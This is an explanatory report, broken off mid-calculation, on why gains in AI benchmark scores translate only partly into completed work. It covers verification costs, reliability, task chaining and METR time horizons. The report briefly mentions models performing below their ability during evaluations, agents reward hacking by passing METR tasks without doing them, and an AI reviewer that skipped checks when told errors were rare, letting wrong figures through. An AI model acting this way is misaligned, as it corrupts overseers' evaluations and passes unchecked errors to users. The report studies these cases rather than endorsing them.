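# AI benchmark scores and completed work: how far capability gains carry over into deployment

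## What benchmark scores and finished work each measure

Developers, buyers and forecasters usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems by a headline capability metric, a single published figure such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. These figures have risen quickly, but they don't measure how much more work people finish as a result. That difference matters to anyone who uses them to forecast wages, the pace of AI research or the danger from a new model.

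### One job, from request to accepted result

The support desk at a company that sells subscriptions online tells the software team that some customers have paid twice this month. The table lists seven steps in the job of fixing this and, beside each, what happens at that point in a typical coding benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks with automatic scoring.

| Step | In the billing job | In a typical coding benchmark |
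|---|---|---|
| Specify | An engineer turns the complaint into a precise fault: the charge repeats when a customer changes plan on the last day of the month. | The designers have already written the specification. |
| Gather context | The engineer finds the relevant code, asks the finance team how refunds work, and learns that an old export to the accountants relies on the faulty behaviour. | The designers supply the code and whatever else the solver needs. |
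| Execute | The engineer writes the fix. | The AI system does this. |
| Check | The engineer runs the tests, reads the change through and tries it on a copy of last month's invoices. | A program runs tests. Nobody reads the code. |
| Rework | A colleague sends the fix back because it breaks the export and lacks documentation. | Absent, though the system may revise its own work before it submits. |
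| Approve | The team's lead signs off, and so does a finance manager, since the change alters invoices. | Absent. |
| Put into use | The team releases the fix, watches the next billing run and refunds the customers. | Absent. |

A benchmark of this kind covers execution and a limited form of checking. End-to-end completion covers everything in the middle column. It means that the work has gone from a request to a result that its user accepts and uses, with all human effort counted. If a model writes a fix in four minutes and an engineer then spends an afternoon establishing that it is safe, the total includes the engineer's afternoon.

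That afternoon is a verification cost, the time and money spent checking whether an output is correct and usable. Connecting the AI system to the company's code, invoice data, permissions and routines is integration. A benchmark's designers do the equivalent work before the test starts. The wait for the finance manager's signature is institutional friction, which is delay or loss caused by rules, approvals, liability, habits and organisational structure. A better model can reduce some of these (a fix with a clear explanation takes less time to check) and leave others unchanged.

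Some work is much easier to check than other work. A task is verifiable if somebody can check its result quickly and objectively, such as a formal proof or code with tests. The billing job is only partly verifiable, because tests can confirm that the double charge has gone but not that the engineer understood what the finance team wanted.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the resulting mismatch an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They add that such tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. In one of their examples, which belongs in the rework row, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before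 a real project could use it. They also point to contamination, where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it, and to multiple-choice formats that let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut.

This evidence is a poor guide to how often current agents fall short, because it stops at December 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. But even a high score on a test that ends at the execution step still gives almost no information about the steps after it.

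### What each kind of measure records

A model is the trained program. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that runs the model, gives it tools (such as a code editor, a web browser, or a place to keep notes), and feeds the results back so that it can continue working towards a goal. The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another, so an agent's score measures the model and scaffold together.

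The simplest measure is the test score, usually the share of a benchmark's tasks that a system gets right. A percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison, so many designers add a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives each year's best result on a test as a percentage of that baseline, so 105% means the model did 5% better than the people. That percentage depends heavily on who the people were and what they knew beforehand.

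A single benchmark can't distinguish the leading models once they all score near the top. A composite capability index addresses this by statistically estimating one score from a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each one is by comparing results from models that have taken more than one, and a model earns a higher index value by doing well on the harder benchmarks. The index has no natural unit. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. Combining benchmarks makes the index less dependent on any one of them, but it still can't measure a step of the work that all of them omit.

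A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The best-known version is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. People often misread the measure, probably because its unit is so familiar. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long the agent works unattended. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) described it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, and warned that the estimates are imprecise.

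The two hours are also the time a newcomer would need, rather than an experienced employee. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it hires to time them start with little or no background, much as a freelancer would. The billing fault might take a freelancer two hours and the engineer who wrote that part of the system twenty minutes. METR gives this difference in background as one reason why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It also notes that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and have standards of success that no algorithm can score.

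An acceptance rate is the share of outputs that a client, a maintainer (the person responsible for a body of code) or an expert judge would accept as finished work. It reflects the objections that lead to rework and part of what an approver looks for. However, a judge has no invoices at stake and may be more lenient or careless than a finance manager.

Uplift studies measure the people using the AI rather than the AI itself. Uplift is the difference between what people accomplish with AI access and what similar people accomplish without it. The choice of comparison group matters because people with an ordinary internet connection are a tougher baseline than people with nothing. An uplift study covers more or fewer steps of the chain depending on how much of the job its designers include.

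Economic outcomes, such as output, revenue, employment and wages, reflect every step in the chain, including those nobody thought to list. In AI research, the nearest equivalent is AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress in AI research. As a rough rule, the more steps a measure covers, the harder it is to tell what the model contributed. The billing company's revenue, for example, may rise because its software team got faster or because a competitor closed.

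### Four distinctions

#### Capability and reliability

Suppose two agents each try to fix ten billing faults, ten times each, and both get the same test score by succeeding in 50 of their 100 attempts. Agent A fixes the same five faults every time and never fixes the other five, while Agent B has an even chance of fixing any fault on each attempt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate such cases with a measure of outcome consistency. They run each of $T$ tasks several times and note the share of runs that succeed: $p_1$ for the first task, $p_2$ for the second, and so on. Consistency, $C$, is then an average over the tasks:

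$$C = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

For agent A, every success rate is 1 or 0, so each squared term is 1 and $C$ is 1. If agent B succeeds in exactly half its runs on each fault, every term is 0 and so is $C$. An agent that failed every time would also have a $C$ of 1, like A, so $C$ is useful only alongside the success rate. Once the company has learned which faults A can handle, it can send A those and keep the rest for people, but it has to check everything B does. A 50% time horizon is also ambiguous because it could describe an agent like A or one like B. METR says the truth is somewhere between the two.

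Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness concerns whether performance holds up when somebody rewords the request or a tool fails. Predictability concerns whether the agent is right when it is confident. Safety covers only how often the agent breaks a rule it was supposed to keep and how much harm follows. They leave safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still score well. For agents that act on outside systems or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, roughly whether the system can recover from an error and whether people can keep control of it.

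#### Working alone and assisting a person

Most widely used benchmarks test the model alone, but in many real deployments people supervise the system, steer it and fit its output into their own work. Stanford HAI describes a growing case for "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI solve the task together. These may rank models differently from tests of the model alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well a team of human and AI performed. One plausible reason is that some mistakes are easier to catch than others. An engineer may get more from an assistant that shows where it is unsure than from a more accurate one that always sounds certain.

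#### Speed and value

In a May note on productivity, METR (2026) gives an example of how far these can differ. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up the documents.

Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour, and AI then halves the time a code change takes. The same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours and now writes four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. METR shows that under simplifying assumptions the gain in value always lies between the other two figures, and that the range widens as the speedup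 becomes more uneven across tasks. If AI made code changes five times as fast, the uplift would be 67% for the old day's work and 200% for the new, and value would rise by 124%.

The ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, which they may not. Still, it explains how a worker can report an enormous speed-up on their own tasks while their employer sees a much smaller one. METR calls low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". A billing team that used to ignore cosmetic flaws might now repair forty of them in a week, and comparing the time spent with the hours those repairs would once have taken would show a very large speed-up.

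#### Best result in a test and ordinary result in use

Before METR measures a model, its staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and correct spurious failures. After the runs, they check that it had a large enough computing budget. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but an office worker with a vague request, the default settings and a spending cap will often get worse results. Stanford HAI notes cases where models did worse in independent testing than their developers had reported, so developers' own figures can be even further from ordinary use.

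A model can exceed its test results, though. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed below their ability during evaluations, and a model can do better after release if users give it more computing time. Each workplace also has its own mix of tasks, which may draw more on a model's strengths or on its weaknesses. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economics working paper, models this mismatch formally.

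### Do the scores run ahead of deployment, or beside it?

Both sides of the main dispute accept that models have become much more capable, but they disagree about what a forecaster can conclude about finished work from those gains.

On one view, deployment trails capability metrics by months. Once a model can do the execution step well, firms have strong reasons to connect it to their systems and learn to check its output, because those that delay lose business to those that don't. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that rapid uptake in some sectors suggests faster deployment wherever organisations see concrete gains. Reliability might improve on a similar schedule. METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, a model that a cautious company would trust would arrive a predictable interval after the model that made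 headlines. Models may also get better at the neglected steps, such as asking the finance team the right question. In the most ambitious version of this view, superintelligence will remove the remaining obstacles. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) attributes that version to many heads of AI companies and rejects it.

The opposing view is that the metrics don't measure what matters in deployment. Benchmarks favour self-contained tasks that a program can score, while an employer pays for work that fits its own circumstances and that somebody is accountable for. There are two separate arguments for this view. Kapoor and colleagues hold that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit the pace of AI's effects, which could be true even if models passed every test. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*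 (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, as a technology that could be transformative and still "normal". The second argument is about the models themselves. The writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that on messy, real research work AI manages far shorter tasks than extrapolated benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

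Whether the gap between benchmark scores and finished work grows is close to the central question. If scores lead deployment by a steady interval, a forecaster should be able to predict finished work by shifting the chart of scores later by that interval. If scores measure something else, the gap changes with each new model and no single shift will align the two. The answer may well differ by trade. Bengio and colleagues note that coding assistants came into wide use among programmers only one to four years after their release, while medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. A company can fix a double charge in its own billing code without asking a regulator, so the approval step, at least, is much easier there than for a diagnosis.

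## Theory: why better models may not finish proportionally more work

Simple arithmetic can produce the pattern either side expects. A gain in capability can lead to a smaller gain in finished work, because people still have to check the output and do the parts that AI can't. It can also lead to a larger one, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes can take on much longer jobs. Three simple mathematical models illustrate these effects with example numbers.

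### Errors that accumulate

Suppose fixing the billing fault takes ten steps, all ten have to be right, and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, regardless of what happened on the others. Its chance of finishing the job is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. At 99% per step the chance is about 90%, so a gain of four percentage points on a benchmark of single steps raises the chance of finishing the job by about 30 points.

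Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the longest job an agent can manage. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and has to finish the whole job with probability $s$, it can handle about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. So a benchmark of short tasks can make progress look as if it is stalling (99% to 99.9% is a tiny move on a chart) while the length of feasible jobs grows tenfold. How much this matters to an employer depends on how long its jobs are. The same improvement takes a ten-step job from 90% to 99% and a hundred-step job from 37% to 90%.

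Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not. Current systems can still do poorly on long sequences. On one type of task in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code that runs a 3D scene through a series of stages, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran inside the Codex coding tool, so the scaffold probably accounts for part of the decline.

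The other doubtful assumption is that nobody notices an error until the end. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of mistakes, and the agent then gets one more try. The chance of getting a step right rises to

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$$

and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 60% to 89%. A mediocre checker has brought the 95% agent almost level with the 99% one. If the check catches only half the mistakes, the agent finishes 77% of the time, and if it catches all of them, 97.5%. Agents already work this way in some fields. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), agents carried out physics analyses that each took around ten hours, and each phase had to pass a review before the next began. Most phases passed after one or two rounds, and people reviewed the analysis afterwards.

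Compounding errors are therefore a serious obstacle mainly where mistakes are hard to spot as they happen. Tests quickly reveal that an agent has charged a customer twice, but they won't show early in the task that it has misunderstood the refund policy.

### Checking and rework

Now treat the fix as a single piece of work that the engineer hands to an agent. The engineer spends $s$ hours specifying it and $v$ hours verifying the result. With probability $p$ the result is good enough. Otherwise the engineer does the job by hand, which takes $h$ hours. The expected time is

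$$s + v + (1 - p)h$$

If the job takes four hours by hand ($h = 4$), with $s = 0.3$ and $v = 0.7$, the engineer spends an hour on every attempt, whether or not it works. The engineer breaks even only when $p$ reaches $(s+v)/h$, or 25%.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected hours, doing the job by hand after one failure | Expected hours, trying the agent again until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
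| 10% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a job takes an engineer four hours by hand. With an agent, the engineer spends one hour specifying the task and verifying the result, and redoes the job by hand if the agent fails. An agent that succeeds half the time then saves an average of one hour, or a quarter of the time. An agent that succeeds less than 25% of the time makes the engineer slower, which is one possible reason experienced developers took longer with AI in a 2025 trial by METR. Even a perfect agent makes this job only four times as fast, because specifying and verifying still take an hour.

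The better results in the last column assume that each attempt is independent of the others, as it was for agent B in the earlier comparison of reliability. Agent A failed on the same faults every time, so it would gain nothing from another try.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test built from professional tasks, estimates time savings with almost the same formula. It adds the model's running time to the time an expert spends reviewing the result, then adds the time the expert needs to do the whole task whenever the model's version fails to beat the expert's. Lijo (2026) works through this calculation in *Counting the Bandages*. Experts took 404 minutes per task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, took about four and a half minutes and beat the expert 39% of the time. An expert using GPT-5 would therefore be 1.12 times as fast if the model gets one try, or 1.39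 times as fast if it gets repeated tries. OpenAI's announcement said that models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the review time.

The speed-up of 1.12 is probably too low, because a draft that loses to the expert's may still need only a small repair. If repairs took no time, the speed-up would be about 3.6. Newer models win far more often than GPT-5 did, so their speed-up should be closer to 3.6. Being right more often can't raise it above that, though, without faster review or less of it.

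By the same formula, if a cheaper model lowers $p$ from 80% to 70%, the engineer loses another 24 minutes per job on average, which usually costs more than the computing saved. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a configuration with a lower price per run can make the whole workflow more expensive when rework increases.

So far $v$ has been fixed and checking has been perfect. Lijo instead lets the worker choose how long to look. If a draft contains an error, the worker needs $\kappa$ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of still having missed it after $V$ minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$. Repairing an error costs $R$ minutes, and an error that slips through costs somebody $c$ minutes later. Checking then pays only if the model's error rate is above

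$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$ (an error that takes ten hours to undo), the threshold is about 0.85%.

When the error rate is above the threshold, a worker who knows it keeps checking until errors slip through in only 0.85% of jobs, whether the model started with errors in 20% of drafts or 2%. A better model therefore makes the work faster but not more accurate, until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Each tenfold cut in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%, provided the threshold error rate is below 0.1%. Lijo finds that the exact result changes if the exponential search rule is replaced with another.

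### Bottlenecks and O-rings

Most jobs contain parts that AI doesn't speed up at all. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors, gives the effect. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the job $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}$$

times as fast. Take a 40-hour week in which AI speeds up 40% of the work fourfold. Those 16 hours shrink to 4, the other 24 stay as they were, and the worker is 1.43 times as fast. Make the AI ten times better again, so that it speeds up its share fortyfold, and the figure rises only to 1.64. It can never pass 1.67. A benchmark that covers only the accelerated 40% would record an enormous improvement.

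Amdahl's law concerns time, and the tasks in it don't affect each other's quality. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993) concerns jobs where they do. Kremer took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simplified form, the value of the output is

$$Y = A \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where $A$ is the value of a perfect result and each $q$ is the quality of one task, between 0 and 1. Because the qualities multiply, one bad task ruins good work elsewhere. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.95 and AI makes five of them perfect, the result goes from 60% of its full value to 77%, and the five remaining human tasks account for all of the shortfall.

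Partial automation also gives the worker more time for the remaining tasks. Suppose an analyst has one day to do a calculation and write an explanation, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and the overall quality is the product of the two. Spending half a day on each gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If a machine does the calculation at a quality of only 0.4, the analyst can spend the whole day on the explanation, and the result is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. Handing over the calculation is therefore worthwhile even though the machine does it less well than the analyst did in half a day.

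*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds a general model around this shift of attention. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm can't decide task by task and may have to automate several together or none. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because a better machine makes the remaining human task more valuable. In the analyst's case, if the machine improves from 0.4 to 0.9, each point of quality in the explanation is worth more than twice as much. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other like this, widely used "exposure" indices, which add up how automatable each task in a job is, will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

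### A score for somebody else's tasks

The models so far assume a single success rate for the AI, but real systems are jagged: very good at some tasks and poor at others that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the long ones.

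In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI's answers are exactly right at scattered points on it. The AI interpolates between these points, and its expected error is largest in the middle of each gap. If the points fall at random with density $\lambda$, a user's task has an average error of $1/(3\lambda)$. A benchmark that takes the same number of questions from every gap, long or short, measures half that average error, $1/(6\lambda)$.

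The user has some tolerance for error, $q$, which is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. Gans combines the two in a ratio, $R = 3\lambda q$. For a user who can't tell good answers from bad and has to rely on the system for everything or nothing, the value of using it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

and the user should adopt it only if $R$ is at least 1. Improving a model from $R = 0.5$ to $R = 0.9$ is therefore worth nothing to this user, since they still won't use it. Going from 1 to 2 is worth 0.5, and going from 2 to 4 only another 0.25.

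Gans then compares three ways to make a model more useful. A developer can increase scale, which adds known points everywhere, or increase regularity by filling the largest gaps. With perfectly even spacing, the ratio $R$ needed for adoption falls from 1 to 0.5. Regularity matters more as models grow, because a model with many known points gains little from a few more in places it already covers. The third option is calibration, which tells users how reliable each answer is so that they can use the good ones and ignore the rest. A calibrated system has some value even below the adoption threshold, but calibration adds less as the model improves because there are fewer bad answers to avoid.

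The factor of two follows from the random spacing and from how this imaginary benchmark picks its questions, so it isn't an estimate of how misleading real benchmarks are. Many real benchmarks use deliberately difficult questions, so their scores could easily understate how well a system does on routine work.

The later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows more generally that losses in deployment can be higher or lower than losses on the benchmark. They are higher exactly when the tasks an organisation uses the system for most are those it handles worst. Suppose a system gets 2% of simple invoices and 20% of foreign ones wrong, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. Its published error rate is 11%, but its error rate will be 16.4% at a firm whose invoices are 80% foreign and 5.6% at a firm whose invoices are 80% simple.

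The decisions that Gans connects to this mismatch are easy to follow with the same numbers:

- **Roll-out and audit.** If a firm can tolerate 10% errors, it should adopt the system only when fewer than about 44% of its invoices are foreign. A firm that already knows it is well below that line has no reason to audit its task mix. A firm that thinks it is somewhere near the line does.
- **Investment in reliability.** Halving the error rate on foreign invoices removes 8 percentage points of errors at the firm that handles mostly foreign ones, but only 5 on the benchmark. Halving the rate on simple invoices removes 0.2 points at that firm.
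- **Verification.** If an uncaught error costs an hour and a reliable check takes five minutes, checking a foreign invoice avoids an expected loss of twelve minutes and is worth doing. For a simple invoice the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, so the firm should skip the check.

A firm can do these calculations only if it knows the system's error rate on each kind of task. Gans therefore wants providers to publish results by task category, so that organisations can weight them for their own use. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a related proposal for "jaggedness profiles" that describe where a model is strong and weak.

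### Organisational task difficulty

Even when a benchmark tests the right kind of task, somebody has already set that task up. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are all given. Organisational difficulty arises when somebody has to find these, reconcile them or obtain them from other people. The two vary independently. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification is technically difficult but organisationally simple. A nurse giving a routine dose of medicine has a technically simple task, but it is organisationally difficult because a physician has to order the dose and a pharmacist has to check it.

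Their main example is an employee in human resources who has to determine the official start dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are scattered among people and documents that disagree. Barres and colleagues describe the surroundings of such a task in four layers:

| Layer | What it covers | In the merger case |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of work | The conditions around the task | A handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and a benefits administrator each hold part of the answer. Some of it is confidential, and there is a deadline. |
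| Coordination requirements | What those conditions force people to do | Somebody has to collect the facts in a sensible order and settle the contradictions. |
| Governance mechanisms | The means an organisation has for doing so | There might be a rule about which document prevails, or a manager who can decide. |
| Performance outcomes | Whether the work succeeded, including how somebody did it | The dates are right and on time, and nobody disclosed anything confidential. |

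The structure of work has six dimensions: how tasks depend on each other, who holds the information, who has authority, what has to happen when, whose interests conflict, and whether conditions change during the work. Barres and colleagues used a language model to look for these in the descriptions of 522 prominent benchmarks. Only 23% were described as including any of the six, though the share was 33% for those published in 2026. Benchmarks that did include one tended to have an easy form of it. Authority was usually represented by a written policy or a confirmation, and only four benchmarks required the agent to get knowledge from colleagues.

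These figures show that benchmarks provide little evidence about organisational difficulty, but they don't show that AI agents handle it badly. One of the few direct comparisons comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark led by Barres. Agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to guide a user through the steps than when they acted alone.

In terms of the earlier models, organisational difficulty adds steps to the chain, slows specifying and verifying, and enlarges the part of the job that AI does not affect. The agent in the merger case could compute the dates in a second and still save almost no time. Replacing the staff with agents would not necessarily remove the problem, because a group of agents with different information, roles and authority is itself an organisation. Barres and colleagues suggest that faster work could make coordination harder, since everyone has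 to adjust to everyone else's output more often.

### Why deployment could jump

In most of these theoretical models, the way people organise the work is fixed. A firm can change it, so finished work may not always trail well behind capability.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can hand several consecutive steps to AI and check only the last. A data scientist, for instance, might let AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then read the report. If one check takes $t$ minutes and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and so on, repeating the whole chain until it works takes

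$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n}$$

minutes of the worker's time on average. The worker pays for checking once, however many steps the chain contains.

This can make it worthwhile to give AI even a step it does badly. In one of their examples (reading their units as minutes), a person needs 25, 6 and 8 minutes for three steps. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 minutes on average. Giving AI all three steps and checking only the final result takes 15.6 minutes on average, even though the chain usually fails and the worker has to run it about four times.

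The order of the steps also affects how much work a firm gives to AI. Demirer and colleagues consider a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the two steps AI does fairly well are adjacent, the firm chains them and gives AI half the work. An index that counted the steps AI can do would give both workflows the same score.

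Gradual improvement can then cause an abrupt reorganisation. Another of their examples has an easy step, which takes a person 8 minutes, and a hard one, which takes 6. Their formulas give the following results as the AI improves:

| AI's success on the easy step | AI's success on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | Almost 0% | Person does both (at exactly 50%, using AI for the easy step costs the same) | 14.0 |
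| 80% | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 90% | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 95% | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 99% | 90% | AI does both, with one check | 4.5 |

Going from 80% to 90% saves about half a minute. The next five points save three minutes, because at around 92% the firm starts to give AI both steps. A forecaster who had seen the firm's results only up to 90% would have concluded that better models hardly matter. The division of labour changes abruptly at around 92%, but the time needed falls continuously, only much faster from there.

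Demirer and colleagues connect this to the productivity J-curve, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues use to explain why technologies such as electricity and computers took so long to raise productivity. Firms first spend heavily on training, new processes and reorganisation. These costs appear long before the resulting output, so measured productivity can dip before it climbs. The chaining model leaves out the cost of reorganising, so it produces the flat stretch and the later rise but no dip.

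Data on where people use AI also offer some support for this theory. Steps done by AI cluster together far more than they would by chance, and a given kind of step is more likely to be done by AI when its neighbours are. AI also does less of the work in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered. This is decent evidence that neighbouring steps matter, but it doesn't test whether firms reorganise suddenly as models improve.

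Checking can also take less time. If an AI reviewer cuts the engineer's verification time in the billing example from 42 minutes to 6, the maximum speed-up rises from 4x to 10x. If the firm stops checking, it rises to about 13x. Lijo tested AI reviewers on short financial briefs, some of which contained a planted error. When the reviewer was told that 30% of the drafts had errors, it checked them all and missed nothing. When the stated rate was 3%, it skipped checking in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it checked a line that exposed it, so the failures came from its choice not to check.

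That experiment tested only one model, and its instructions stated the costs. Still, it suggests that AI can take over checking only if somebody knows how often the first AI is wrong, which can only be learned by checking its work. At Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, a firm would need 352 consecutive error-free drafts to be 95% confident that it could stop checking. A high-volume billing department might produce that many in a few days, but reaching that number could take decades for mergers.

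### What decides between slow and sudden

How easily people can recognise a bad final result seems to matter most. Chaining assumes that one look at the final report exposes a mistake made three steps earlier, and that checking the report takes no longer than if AI had written only the report. This is roughly true of verifiable tasks but much less true of a market analysis, where an error in the data may not show in the text. If people have to inspect the intermediate steps, most of the saving disappears and progress looks more like the slow checking model.

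Running a chain of steps four times helps if each run has an independent chance of success and a failed run does no harm. But the agent may make the same mistake every time, or a failed run may have already charged customers.

The firm also has to be free to rearrange the work. A hospital, for example, can't decide on its own to drop the pharmacist's check. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change* that relying on AI makes decisions more variable, which causes problems when other parts of the organisation depend on those decisions. Modular organisations, whose parts depend less on each other, can adopt AI in one place without redesigning the rest.

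A forecast of gradual macroeconomic change can be consistent with abrupt changes at individual firms, because firms have different workflows, task mixes and tolerances for error, and so should cross their thresholds at different times. The total could rise smoothly even if every firm reorganised overnight. The main exception would be a trade where many firms do similar work with the same few models. A new release could then push most of them past the threshold within months. This is probably most likely in software development, because it has shared tools and automatic tests.

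## Automatically scored benchmarks: how they are built and what they predict

Researchers have measured AI agents most thoroughly in software development because a program can check much of the work. Sudden change also seems most likely there for the same reason. The best-known result is METR's time horizon. Each published figure depends on paid human experts, about a thousand agent runs and one fitted curve, and critics have questioned all three.

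### From task times to a time horizon

To measure how long people take on most tasks in its suite, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, reports that each task usually has about four human attempts. METR combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For times of 1, 2 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 3.2 hours, while the ordinary average is 6.3.

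A task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, because each fix exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Next, the agent gets six independent runs at each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR then looks for reward hacks, which are runs in which the agent passed without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before any score is changed. The agent's speed isn't part of the calculation, although agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

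Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero and $p$ is 50%. Similar tasks count for less in the fit: thirty variants of one puzzle together have the same weight as about five and a half unrelated tasks.

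Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours:

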